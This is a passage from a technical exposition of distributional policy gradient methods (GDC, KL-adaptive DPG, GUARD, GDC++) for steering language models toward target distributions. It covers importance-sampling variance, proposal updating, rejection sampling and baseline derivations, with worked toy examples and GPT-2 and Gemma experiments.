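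Real tokens aren't independent, and length alone doesn't make the variance large. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the effect of length depends on whether each added coordinate brings a comparable new difference between the two distributions. If p and q differ only in how they choose the first sentence, the rest of the text adds nothing to the variance. If the target requires a certain word, greater length reduces the variance, because a longer text has more chances to contain the word, so Z rises and 1/Z falls. The opposite holds for a banned word.

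The exponential estimate is most relevant to targets that change the style or vocabulary throughout a text. It also applies when q differs slightly from p at every position, for instance because q was trained for another purpose. In that case, the weights for whole texts can be nearly useless even though the two models give almost the same probabilities for each token.

### How many samples are enough

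The second moment can greatly overstate the number of samples needed for a good estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this number is often of order exp(L), where L = KL(p||q) is the average of log w over texts from p. If log w is typically within s of L for these texts, then about exp(L + O(s)) samples are sufficient and about exp(L − O(s)) are necessary.

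Their upper bound shows where the condition on s comes in. With exp(L + t) draws, the average absolute error in estimating the mean of f is at most

‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr[ log w(Y) > L + t/2 ] )

where Y is a text from p and ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under p. More draws shrink the first term. The second term depends on the chance that a text from p has a weight far above the typical one, and it can stay large for a long time.

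The lower bound uses f(x) = 1 for every text, so the estimate is the average weight, whose true value is 1. If log w is concentrated around L and there are far fewer than exp(L) draws, the average weight is probably too low. Since the average of P(x)/q(x) is the usual estimate of Z, a run with too few samples will typically underestimate Z.

The two criteria differ in how they average the same weights:

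1 + χ²(p||q) = E_{x∼p}[ w(x) ] and exp(KL(p||q)) = exp( E_{x∼p}[ log w(x) ] )

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a few very large weights, so the KL figure is never larger than the χ² figure. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between them has no upper limit, and gives an example, outside language modelling, in which the KL divergence is finite while the mean squared error is infinite.

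For a filter target sampled from a, both criteria give 1/Z, because every text from p has weight 1/Z. For the normally distributed reward, KL(p||a) is σ²/(2β²), so exp(KL) is the square root of the second moment. At β = 0.5, exp(KL) is about 7, while the second moment is about 55. At β = 0.1, exp(KL) is e⁵⁰, which is still impractically large.

Chatterjee and Diaconis use an example that resembles a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of two. The proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The second moment is about 2.8 million, while exp(KL) is about 3,700. The value of exp(KL) is only a rough order of magnitude, because log w has a spread of about 3.9, compared with an L of 8.2.

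The χ² criterion limits the mean squared error, which a very rare batch with an enormous weight can dominate. The KL criterion concerns the average absolute error, so it comes closer to describing an ordinary batch. The required sample size also depends on which functions one wants to estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that, when the second moment is finite, accuracy for every f in a suitably broad class requires on the order of χ² samples.

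Most training steps may point in roughly the right direction once the number of samples N is well above exp(KL), but one text with a huge weight can still move the policy far in the wrong direction in a single update. Some variants of DPG clip the weights for this reason.

The two measures can rank proposals in opposite orders, as the toy case with the fixed target p = (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3) shows.

| Proposal (A, B, C, D) | exp(KL(p‖q)) | Second moment | Effective sample size of 500 draws |
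| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01), the original model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 15 |
| (0.45, 0.05, 1/3, 1/6) | 2 | 2 | 250 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001) | 5.9 | 112 | 4.5 |

The last proposal is closer to p in forward KL than the original model is, and 85% of its samples pass the filter, compared with 3% for the original model. Yet the second moment of its weights is more than three times as large, almost entirely because of D, which has weight (1/3)/0.001 = 333. Despite the figure of 5.9, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at six draws, because log w under p is −0.24 for C and 5.8 for D and so doesn't concentrate around its average of 1.8.

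### Noisy gradients

Unequal weights can harm training in several ways that require different remedies. The most familiar is noise. When the original model is the proposal, a batch of 100 draws contains on average two copies of C and one of D. About 37% of batches contain no D, and 5% contain neither C nor D, so a single batch may move the policy in the wrong direction or not at all.

These errors cancel over many batches because the gradient is correct on average. Larger batches or a smaller learning rate reduce their effect, at a cost in computation. Noise of this kind is also easy to detect. One can estimate the effective sample size from the weights in the batch:

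(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The unknown Z cancels in the effective sample size formula, so P(x)/q(x) can replace w(x). Agapiou and colleagues note that if k weights are equal and the rest are zero, the formula gives exactly k. A batch of 100 texts in which three pass therefore has a measured effective sample size of 3, which accurately reflects how few texts contribute to the estimate.

### Texts that the proposal almost never produces

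With the proposal (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001), a batch of 500 draws contains no D with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. In such a batch, about 425 draws are C, all with the same weight, and the rest have weight zero. The measured effective sample size is therefore about 425, although the true value is 4.5. If the batch contains one D, the measured value falls to about 4. So the measured value is high only when the batch misses D, which holds a third of the target's probability.

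The updates from these batches also all raise the probability of C, so the training curve looks smooth while the policy moves towards always writing C. If the policy is also the proposal, each batch without D tends to make D even rarer.

This is mathematically the same variance as before, and it averages out in the same way with enough draws. In a run of a million draws from this fixed proposal, D appears about 1,000 times, each time with 425 times the weight of a C. If D had a probability of one in a billion under q, it would almost certainly not appear in the run at all. The number of samples therefore determines whether a rare text adds noise or is absent.

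Other statistics computed from the weights have the same problem. A common practice is to estimate the variance from the samples and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimate will probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart p and q are. Their bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. Their coin example uses more practical sample sizes. Over runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was misleading about the real error.

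They have no proof that the same thing happens to diagnostics that divide by the sum of the weights, as the measured effective sample size does, but the toy case shows how it can. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) separately object, in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, that the formula's derivation needs so many assumptions and approximations that it is hard to regard the result as even a reasonable approximation of the true effective sample size.

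Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which is to compute the largest weight as a share of the total, average this share over repeated batches, and see whether the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the toy case, the largest share is about 0.002 in a batch without D and about 0.5 in a batch with one D. The average over many batches is about 0.18, so the check correctly fails. But it works here because some of the repeated batches contain D. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample in which about half of the target's probability is on one point that the proposal rarely draws, and the check passes long before the estimates are accurate.

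Information from outside the proposal is more reliable. Three exact samples from p would have a 70% chance of including D at least once. A single D would expose the problem, because its ratio P(x)/q(x) is 10, whereas every passing text in a batch without D has a ratio of 0.024. Zhao and colleagues develop a related test, in which averaging log(P(x)/q(x)) over exact samples from p gives an upper bound on log Z, and samples from the proposal give a lower bound. A large gap between the bounds shows that the proposal and the target differ, even when the proposal's own samples show no sign of it. Exact samples are hard to get, but for a filter with a moderate Z, rejection sampling from the model a can supply a few. A text already known to be good can also reveal a missed region if its ratio is enormous.

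### A wrong estimate of Z

With the same proposal, a batch of 500 draws gives an estimate of Z of about 0.02 if the batch contains no D, 0.04 if it contains one and 0.06 if it contains two. The average over many batches is the correct 0.03, but no single batch gives a value close to it.

For DPG with a single target, this does little harm to the update, because Z only scales the learning rate. It does more harm to the evaluation. Khalifa and colleagues estimate the forward KL with the identity

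KL(p||π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_{x∼q}[ (P(x)/q(x)) log( P(x)/π(x) ) ]

Suppose π equals this proposal and we estimate both Z and the average from one batch that doesn't contain D. The formula then gives a divergence of about 0.16, although the true value is 1.78. Training appears almost finished, even though the policy gives D 0.1% of the probability instead of 33%.

Errors in Z also affect the update itself when each prompt has its own Z_c, or when the pseudo-reward is not proportional to P(x). Pooling draws helps because the average of P(x)/q(x) over all draws so far remains a valid estimate of Z even if q changes during the run. Khalifa et al. and Go et al. both keep such a running average.

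An accurate estimate of Z doesn't guarantee good gradients. Go and colleagues checked their estimate on a softened filter for the word "amazing", for which they could calculate Z from the word's frequency. The running average converged to the true value, and policies trained with the estimate did about as well as policies trained with the true Z. On the same task, forward-KL training still lagged behind their other versions, even with batches of 2,048. A bad estimate of Z therefore probably doesn't explain the lag, which they attribute to highly variable pseudo-rewards.

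### When no policy can equal the target

All of these problems come from estimating the gradient from too few or badly placed samples. A policy can also fail to match p because no setting of its parameters reproduces p, and an exact gradient would not fix this.

Khalifa and colleagues mention a filter that shows how importance weights can have low variance even when the policy is unlikely to learn the target. The filter uses a hash function to turn each text into an effectively random number, and passes the text if the number is even. Half of all texts pass, so Z is 0.5, the second moment is 2 and about half of every batch is useful. But to write only passing texts, the policy would have to choose its words so that the hash came out even, which a neural network is very unlikely to learn. Its forward KL would stay near log 2, its initial value, however many samples it received.

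They also tested whether something similar limits ordinary word constraints. Collecting the 4,600 texts with "amazing" from their million draws took about 48 hours. They set aside 500 of these for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the rest. The texts are exact samples from p with equal weights, so weight variance doesn't affect the fine-tuning. At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised the share but also the validation loss, a sign that the model was memorizing its training texts.

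Khalifa and colleagues take this as a hint that such constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. The result is weaker evidence about what GPT-2 can represent, because about 4,100 short texts is a small training set. The model might have reached a higher share with many more texts before it began to memorize them. The experiment shows that a pass rate well below 100% can have causes other than the importance weights.

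Go and colleagues tested a target that the policy could certainly represent. They started from a GPT-2 model further trained on film reviews and set the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, as the target. Forward-KL training still made slow progress, so the policy family was not the cause in that case.

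## Choosing and updating the proposal

A policy that has learned something about p is usually a better proposal than the original model, so it makes sense to update q during training. The 2019 algorithm replaced q with π whenever π had lower perplexity on held-out texts, but nobody has such texts when the target is a filter applied to GPT-2. Khalifa and colleagues therefore designed a rule that needs only P and the texts drawn during training, and they call the resulting algorithm KL-adaptive DPG. They call the whole approach, from stating the requirements to training the policy, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

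### KL-adaptive DPG

The algorithm uses the same loop as the 2019 version, and only the test for updating q is new. Both π and q start equal to a. The algorithm draws K texts from q and updates π on each one with the weight P(x)/q(x), while q stays fixed. It then estimates KL(p||π) and KL(p||q) from the same K texts. If the estimate for π is lower, it copies π into q. Otherwise, it keeps the old q for the next K texts.

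Keeping q fixed between tests lets the program generate many texts at once and still weight them correctly, because the weight P(x)/q(x) uses the text's probability under q, the model that generated it, rather than under the current policy. If a test fails, π keeps its updates and continues training.

In the GPT-2 runs, K was 20,480, or ten batches of 2,048, so q stayed fixed for at least ten updates at a time. With the 3,000 updates per run given in the paper's appendix, q could change at most 300 times. The main text gives 30,000 steps.

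### Estimating the divergence

The test needs an estimate of the forward KL without samples from p and without knowing Z. We start from the definition and write p(x) as P(x)/Z inside the logarithm:

KL(p||π) = Σₓ p(x) log( P(x) / (Z π(x)) )

Since p sums to one, −log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

KL(p||π) = −log Z + Σₓ p(x) log( P(x)/π(x) )

The remaining sum is an average over p. Importance sampling turns it into an average over q, and writing p as P/Z once more gives

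KL(p||π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_{x∼q}[ (P(x)/q(x)) log( P(x)/π(x) ) ]

Replacing π with q inside the logarithm gives KL(p||q). We can compute everything on the right-hand side except Z for a text drawn from q, and texts with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing.

For Z, the algorithm averages P(x)/q(x) over the K texts of iteration i, counting iterations from zero, and merges the result Ẑᵢ into a running value:

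Z_MA ← (i · Z_MA + Ẑᵢ) / (i + 1)

This is the plain mean of all the estimates so far, although Khalifa and colleagues call it a moving average. It remains a valid estimate of Z when q changes, but early estimates from a poor proposal count as much as later ones from a good proposal. In the four-text example with K = 20,480, the typical error of an estimate is 4% with q = a and 0.8% with q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1).

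A wrong Z distorts the reported divergences, but it can't change the outcome of the test. When we subtract the two estimates, −log Z cancels and 1/Z only rescales the difference. So π replaces q exactly when

Σₖ (P(xₖ)/q(xₖ)) log( π(xₖ)/q(xₖ) ) > 0

Like the 2019 rule, this one compares log-probabilities under π and q, but it uses weighted samples instead of held-out texts.

However, the test reuses the K texts on which the algorithm has just trained π, so it is biased towards accepting π. The bias is probably small when many texts pass the filter, but it can be large when few do. Khalifa and colleagues found that 0.009% of GPT-2's texts contain "Vampire", so 20,480 texts contain about two on average. Training has just raised the probability of those two texts, and the test then checks whether their probability has gone up, so for rare words it almost always accepts π early in training.

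### Which proposals pass the test

Suppose that 1,000 draws from a contain exactly 20 copies of C and 10 of D, each with weight 1, and that π has reached (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The sum in the test is

20 · log(0.4/0.02) + 10 · log(0.1/0.01) ≈ 83

This is positive, so π becomes the new proposal. The forward KL falls from 3.51 to 0.74 and the second moment of the weights from 33 to 2.2, so the effective sample size of the next batch is about fifteen times as large.

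If π had instead reached (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001), the sum would be 20 · log(0.849/0.02) + 10 · log(0.001/0.01) ≈ 52, which is also positive. The test would be correct that the forward KL had fallen, since it would now be 1.78. But the second moment would have risen to about 112, so the test can replace a proposal with one whose weights are noisier. 20,480 draws from the original model are equivalent to about 610 equally weighted texts, while the same number from the new proposal would be equivalent to about 180.

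Khalifa and colleagues also tried the test with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(x) − π(x)| over all texts. In this example it does worse:

| Proposal (A, B, C, D) | Forward KL | Total variation | Second moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01), the original model | 3.51 | 0.97 | 33.3 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001) | 1.78 | 0.33 | 112 |

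A total variation test would replace the second proposal with the third, but a KL test would keep the second. Total variation counts only the amount by which the policy's probability of D falls short of the target's. The KL divergence includes the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the policy's, which is large when the policy almost never generates D.

One could also test the second moment itself. The same texts sampled from q can be used to estimate it for π, as the average of P(x)²/(q(x)π(x)) divided by Z². This test would reject the third proposal here. But a few texts with very small π(x) dominate the average, so in a real run the estimate would be less reliable than the KL estimate.

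All of these tests use only texts sampled from q, so they can miss texts that q rarely produces. Suppose the current proposal produces C with probability 0.849 and D with probability one in a million. A set of 20,480 draws then has a 98% chance of containing no D. In that case, every text that counts is a C, and π passes exactly when it produces C more often than q does. A policy that never produces D can therefore pass, while a policy equal to p fails because p gives C a probability of only 0.667.

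In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to GDC's divergence estimates. Their benchmark avoids the problem by measuring the forward KL on exact samples from p. To get these, they drew 50 million responses for each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and set aside 250 passing responses per task. This is practical for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but it takes far more compute than most single training runs.

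### Experiments with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues began with 17 filter targets for GPT-2 small. Nine required the text to contain a specific word, ranging in frequency from "US" (in 0.7% of the original model's texts) to "amusing" (0.006%). Four required at least one word from a topic list, such as kitchen terms, and four required a classifier to label the text as, for example, very positive or clickbait.

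Averaged over the 17 tasks, the forward KL fell steadily and the share of passing texts rose smoothly. Some of the reward-maximizing baselines produced passing texts more often but lost much of their diversity, and one that used P as its reward produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples.

GDC's average pass rate was below 100% and still rising when training stopped. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) later suggest that satisfying the constraint and staying close to the original model may be competing objectives. They do compete in the sense that p is at a distance of −log Z from a, so a policy must move away from a to approach p, but this does not explain why a policy would stop short of p.

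Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with PPLM and CTRL on sentiment, using 100 continuations of each of five openings such as "The pizza". PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations during generation, and CTRL is a model about 14 times as large that responds to control codes. When all three methods used the same sampling settings, the classifier accepted 56% of GDC's positive texts, 52% of PPLM's and 28% of CTRL's. For negative texts the shares were 51%, 14% and 16%. CTRL reached 78% and 44% with its own recommended settings. GDC's texts had the lowest perplexity, but the model used to measure it had the architecture of GPT-2 small, which probably favours a policy that started as GPT-2 small.

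The other experiments concern requirements on the output as a whole. The original model, a, was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, judging by their pronouns. To find the coefficients λ for the target a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)), the researchers drew 20,000 texts from a, weighted each by exp(λ·φ(x)), and adjusted λ until the weighted averages of the features φ were near the desired values.

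| Requirement | Desired | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| – art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| – business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| – sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only sports / half women | 100% / 50% | 17.5% / 7.4% | 92.9% / 31.9% |
| Only art / half women | 100% / 50% | 11.4% / 7.4% | 88.6% / 36.6% |
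| Only business and politics / half women | 100% / 50% | 10.1% / 7.4% | 82.4% / 37.7% |
| Only science / half women | 100% / 50% | 1.2% / 7.4% | 74.7% / 28.8% |

Every figure moved in the right direction, and a single run could raise some features while lowering others. Khalifa and colleagues say the last four runs, which combine a filter with a distributional requirement, reached the desired values. This overstates the results, since the share of women ended between 29% and 38% in all four.

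Noisy weights can't explain why the run with the single requirement of 50% women fell short. When the proposal is a, the second moment for that target is only about 3.6, so a batch of 2,048 is equivalent to about 560 equally weighted texts. Part of the shortfall may come from the target, because the researchers stopped adjusting λ when the squared error fell below 0.01. That allows an error of ten percentage points, so p may have contained only about 40% women. The same tolerance could account for the missing 7% in the sports run, but not for science ending at 20% instead of 40%.

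The forward KL, which training minimizes, also changes little near the goal. If the policy were right in every other respect, producing 36.7% women instead of 50% would leave a divergence of 0.04, about 94% less than the 0.65 at the start.

### The ablation of the adaptive step

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether updating the proposal helps by training three versions of the algorithm on three words, "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", each roughly ten times rarer than the one before. One version used the KL test, one used total variation, and one kept q = a throughout. They ran each with three random seeds for 10,000 updates.

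As expected from the effective sample size, both adaptive versions converged much faster than the fixed one, and the gap widened as the word became rarer. A batch of 2,048 texts from GPT-2 contains on average 14 with "US", one with "Paris" and 0.2 with "Vampire". These averages stay the same throughout a run with a fixed proposal, but an adaptive proposal produces more texts with the required word as the policy improves. The KL and total variation versions converged at similar rates, so the weakness of total variation in the four-text example did not appear on these tasks.

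With q = a and a filter target, DPG with a fixed proposal amounts to fine-tuning on accepted samples, which is a familiar baseline. The ablation is therefore evidence that DPG with an updated proposal can beat this baseline when each accepted text contributes to only one update. It is weaker evidence that DPG can beat fine-tuning that reuses the accepted texts over several passes.

The experiment doesn't show that the test itself matters, because no version copied π into q at fixed intervals regardless of the estimates, and none sampled from the current policy at every step. Later versions of DPG often sample from the current policy, and some of these use clipped weights instead of a frozen proposal.

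### When the original model almost never passes

A proposal can adapt only if some of the sampled texts pass. When *Z* is one in a million, 20,480 draws from *a* have only a 2% chance of including a passing text.

One remedy is to ask the model for what we want. Kim and colleagues do this in GUARD, their framework for generating texts that always meet a requirement. Their "warm start" has three steps before DPG begins:

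1. Put an instruction such as *Next sentence should contain "amazing"* in front of the model, and draw 10,000 texts.
2. Keep the texts that pass the filter.
3. Fine-tune the policy on them without the instruction, so that it learns to write such texts unprompted.

DPG then uses the current policy as the proposal, updating the proposal at every step without a KL test. The target is still a(x)b(x), where a is the original model without the instruction.

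The warm start alone trains the policy toward the wrong distribution, because a prompted model writes passing texts in different proportions from the original model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, prompted texts tended to be generic and to use "amazing" near the beginning, while under p the word appears at all positions about equally often. The weights in the DPG phase correct this, as long as the warm-started policy still produces some of the texts that prompting makes too rare. A long warm start could make the policy resemble the proposal (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001), which has a high pass rate but almost never samples from one region.

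With the correction and 800,000 draws in total, the share of Gemma-2B's texts containing "amazing" rose from 0.23% to 41.6%. The passing texts were nearly as diverse as exact samples from p. They scored 0.040 on a measure of how much texts overlap in five-word sequences, compared with 0.032 for the exact samples and 0.156 for prompting alone.

The other task started from a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. Given a sad opening, the model had to write a story ending with a sentence that a classifier rated as very positive. With 1.5 million draws and the prompt "This is a happy ending story:", the pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. DPG without the warm start improved slowly at first on both tasks because so few texts passed, and the warm start removed most of that delay.

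Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on accepted samples from a, which improved them for a while before they reached a plateau. With "amazing", the warm-started DPG beat every fine-tuned model on both pass rate and closeness to p. They attribute the plateau partly to the growing difference between the policy and the model that supplies the texts, but this seems doubtful because the accepted texts are exact samples from p and remain the right training data however far the policy moves. A shortage of accepted texts is a more likely cause. At a pass rate of 0.23%, 800,000 draws yield about 1,840 of them, while the final DPG policy would produce that many in fewer than 5,000 draws.

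A broader test by Xun and colleagues gave a different result. They compared several training methods on 21 tasks in which the required feature had a probability between 0.001% and 10%. None of the earlier methods they tested, including GDC and an on-policy version of DPG, was more efficient than fine-tuning on accepted samples. At about a million model calls, the median fine-tuning run had only 304 accepted texts to learn from, but it was still competitive with the other methods.

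Several differences could explain the conflict. Xun and colleagues carefully tuned their fine-tuning baseline, using a low learning rate and updating only the last four of 24 layers, which probably limits memorization. The training methods' high divergences came mostly from failed runs on the rarest tasks, some of which are more than a hundred times rarer than the two tasks Kim and colleagues used. The benchmark's two DPG recipes, from Khalifa and colleagues and from Go and colleagues, also lack a prompted warm start, which is the remedy for those failures. We therefore don't know whether a warm-started DPG would beat well-tuned fine-tuning across the benchmark. The two studies agree that prompting takes little compute but plateaus far from p.

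Khalifa and colleagues point out that when a target combines several constraints, a policy already trained for some of them is also a natural first proposal. Suppose that one text in 100 from the original model meets the first constraint and one in 10,000 meets both. A policy that matches the first target meets both constraints once in 100 draws, so neither stage starts with a pass rate below one in 100. Khalifa and colleagues expect this approach to help but did not test it.

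### Rejecting the texts that still fail

A policy that passes 41.6% of the time is a great improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that any given output will pass. Kim and colleagues argue that training alone can't provide that guarantee. They cite their hardness theorem and, for everyday filters, the simpler fact that a softmax never outputs an exact zero, though neither argument limits how close training can come.

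GUARD therefore adds a rejection step at generation time. It draws texts from the trained policy until one passes, and outputs that one. If Z′ is the policy's pass rate, the output has the distribution π_b(x) = π(x)b(x)/Z′. Every text with p(x) > 0 passes the filter, so π(x) = Z′π_b(x) for all the texts that matter, and substituting this into the forward KL gives

KL(p||π) = KL(p||π_b) − log Z′

The first term on the right is the error that remains after rejection, and the second grows with the number of draws per output. Both are non-negative, so lowering the policy's forward KL lowers an upper bound on each. DPG's objective is therefore a good fit for a policy that will serve as the proposal for a rejection sampler.

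For Gemma-2B, rejection needs 2.4 draws per text instead of 435, and the remaining divergence from p is 0.63. The four-text example shows what the step can't repair:

| Policy (A, B, C, D) | KL(p‖π) | Remaining after rejection | −log Z′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001) | 1.78 | 1.61 | 0.16 |

About half of the first policy's samples fail, but those that pass are in nearly the right proportions, so rejecting the failures removes almost all of the error. The second policy's samples rarely fail, but rejection leaves it almost as far from p as before because it hardly ever generates D.

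A stricter sampler can also correct the proportions. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts a text with probability min(1, P(x)/(βπ(x))). A larger β gives a closer match to p but accepts fewer texts. With the first policy and β = 0.1, it accepts half of the Cs and all of the Ds, which gives the exact ratio of 2 to 1 and keeps 30% of draws. The second policy would need β = 10 for an exact match and would keep 0.3% of draws, a tenth as many as rejection sampling from the untrained model.

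Khalifa and colleagues had suggested making this last correction with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which repeatedly propose a replacement for the current text and accept or reject it. Kim and colleagues tried one version, starting from a policy that was still some way from p. To halve the error in where "amazing" appeared, quasi-rejection sampling needed 1.36 times as many draws as plain rejection sampling, while the Markov chain needed ten times as many.

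### Memory, batch size and the disco toolkit

Keeping a frozen proposal takes memory. The program already holds the policy, with its gradients and optimizer state, and the original model, which it needs to compute P(x) = a(x)b(x). At the start q equals a, so one frozen copy can serve as both. After the first replacement, q needs its own weights, which take under half a gigabyte for GPT-2 small but 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each. The proposal adds little computation, because the program has to generate the texts anyway. Most of the extra computation is scoring the K texts under the updated policy for the KL test. Khalifa and colleagues used two V100 graphics processors per run, and the longest run took about 72 hours.

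*disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023) describes the design of an open-source Python library that implements the method. The user wraps a language model in an object that can sample and score texts, and defines features as Python functions. A call such as `base.constrain([amazing], [1])` returns the unnormalized target, and a "tuner" object then trains a policy towards it. If the desired value for a yes-or-no feature is 1, the result is a filter target. For a value such as 0.5, the library fits the coefficients λ.

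According to the documentation in NAVER Labs Europe's *tuners package*, the tuner by default makes 1,024 updates with 1,024 texts each, evaluates the divergences every 16 updates, and uses the KL divergence to decide when to update the proposal. The user can also supply a separate starting proposal, such as a prompted or warm-started model. According to the guide to NAVER's *disco*, the program logs the estimated forward KL for both the policy and the proposal, so a growing gap between the two shows that the proposal has fallen behind the policy. Both estimates come from the proposal's own texts, so they share the blind spot described above.

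The default batch of 1,024 may be too small for rare requirements. Kruszewski and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to include "amazing" with batches of 128 to 4,096 texts, adjusting the number of updates so that every run used about 4.1 million texts. Policies trained with small batches produced the word often enough, but their forward KL was extremely high, a sign of degeneration that the pass rate alone would not have revealed. These batches initially contained fewer than one passing text on average, so each early update pushed the policy towards whichever text happened to pass.

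The run with batches of 4,096 reached a pass rate of 57% and a forward KL of 1.47. Kim and colleagues' identity implies that plain rejection would lower the divergence to about 0.91. Quasi-rejection sampling with β = 0.02 lowered it to 0.08, while keeping one text in ten.

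## Baselines and GDC++

Larger batches and better proposals make DPG's updates less noisy. Reinforcement learning researchers often reduce noise another way, by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Korbak and colleagues adapted this to DPG and called the result GDC++. It changes one line of the KL-adaptive loop and uses only quantities the program already has.

### The on-policy baseline

The usual baseline is the average reward. When texts come from the policy itself, DPG's pseudo-reward is P(x)/π(x), whose average under π is Z. Subtracting Z gives

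E_{x∼π}[ (P(x)/π(x) − Z) ∇log π(x) ] = E_{x∼π}[ (P(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x) ] − Z · E_{x∼π}[ ∇log π(x) ]

The last average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The pseudo-reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Here it equals Z(p(x)/π(x) − 1), which is positive if the policy gives x less probability than the target p does and negative if it gives x more.

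The baseline lets the algorithm directly lower the probability of each failing text it samples. Without it, no text has a negative multiplier, so the algorithm can lower a text's probability only by raising that of others. At π = a in the four-text example, the baseline changes the multiplier from 0 to −0.03 for A and B, and from 1 to 0.97 for C and D.

Go and colleagues also derive baselines by rewriting the objective, in a way that covers other divergences too. For the forward KL, we can add π(x) − p(x) to every term without changing the total, since p and π both sum to one:

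KL(p||π) = Σₓ [ p(x) log( p(x)/π(x) ) − p(x) + π(x) ]

Each term of this sum is non-negative and is zero only if π(x) = p(x). For a failing text, the term is π(x), which penalizes the policy for any probability it assigns to that text. Differentiating the added π(x) gives the baseline.

### The off-policy baseline

Subtracting the constant Z is wrong when the texts are sampled from a proposal q other than π, because ∇log π(x) averages to zero under π but generally not under q. In the four-text example with one adjustable score per text, the correct expected step is proportional to p(x) − π(x). Subtracting Z off-policy would change it to p(x) − q(x), which doesn't depend on the policy. With q = a, training would therefore not stop at π = p, but would keep raising C's score twice as fast as D's until the policy generated almost nothing but C.

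Korbak and colleagues therefore multiply the baseline by the ratio π(x)/q(x), which corrects for sampling from q. The advantage becomes

A(x) = P(x)/q(x) − Z · π(x)/q(x)

To see that the new term adds no bias, write out its average under q:

E_{x∼q}[ Z (π(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x) ] = Z Σₓ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Z Σₓ ∇π(x) = 0

The last step again uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The first step requires q(x) to be positive wherever π(x) is. A softmax guarantees this, but common shortcuts such as sampling only from the 50 most likely next tokens would violate it. The average of A(x) under q is Z − Z = 0, and setting q = π recovers the on-policy version.

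### Using an estimate of Z

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward changes whenever the policy does, so old samples give an outdated baseline. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the algorithm can use the running estimate of Z it already keeps as the baseline.

An inaccurate estimate does not bias the gradient as long as it is independent of the texts to which the algorithm applies it. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) states this condition for REINFORCE in general, where any constant independent of the sample will do. An estimate Ẑ from earlier batches meets the condition. Its error only affects the noise: on-policy, the second moment of p(x)/π(x) − Ẑ/Z is

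χ²(p||π) + (Ẑ/Z − 1)²

An estimate that is 50% too high adds only 0.25, but one more than twice the true value is worse than no baseline, at least by this measure. Such errors are most likely early in training, when χ² is so large that the extra term hardly matters.

Including the current batch in Ẑ introduces a small bias. If we compute Ẑ only from a batch of N on-policy texts and subtract it from the weights of the same texts, the expected gradient is (1 − 1/N) times the true one. It points in the right direction but is 0.4% too short for N = 256. Off-policy, the direction can also change slightly, but the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In Korbak and colleagues' detailed pseudocode, the running estimate changes only after each iteration's policy updates, so a baseline taken from it is independent of the new texts.

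Go and colleagues divide P(x) by the estimate Ẑ and then subtract 1. This gives the same direction as subtracting Ẑ, since P/(Ẑπ) − 1 = (P/π − Ẑ)/Ẑ, but it also divides the step by Ẑ. Until the first text passes a strict filter, Ẑ is zero, so this version is undefined, while subtracting Ẑ·π(x)/q(x) has no effect.

### How much noise the baseline removes

Suppose first that ∇log π(x) has the same length for every text. The noise then depends on the second moment of the multiplier. Dividing everything by Z, the baseline replaces w = p/π with w − 1, and since w averages to 1,

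E_{x∼π}[ (w(x) − 1)² ] = E_{x∼π}[ w(x)² ] − 1

The baseline always lowers the second moment by exactly 1. This makes little difference when the second moment is 33.3, but it removes all of the noise when π = p. Then every text has w = 1, so without a baseline the algorithm keeps raising the probability of whatever it samples. If a batch of 30 contains 17 copies of C and 13 of D, the policy moves towards D even though it was already correct. With the baseline, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

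Gradient lengths differ in practice, and the best constant depends on them. Writing R(x) for the pseudo-reward, the part of the gradient's variance that depends on the baseline B is E[(R(x) − B)²‖∇log π(x)‖²]. Setting its derivative with respect to B to zero gives

B* = E_{x∼π}[ R(x) ‖∇log π(x)‖² ] / E_{x∼π}[ ‖∇log π(x)‖² ]

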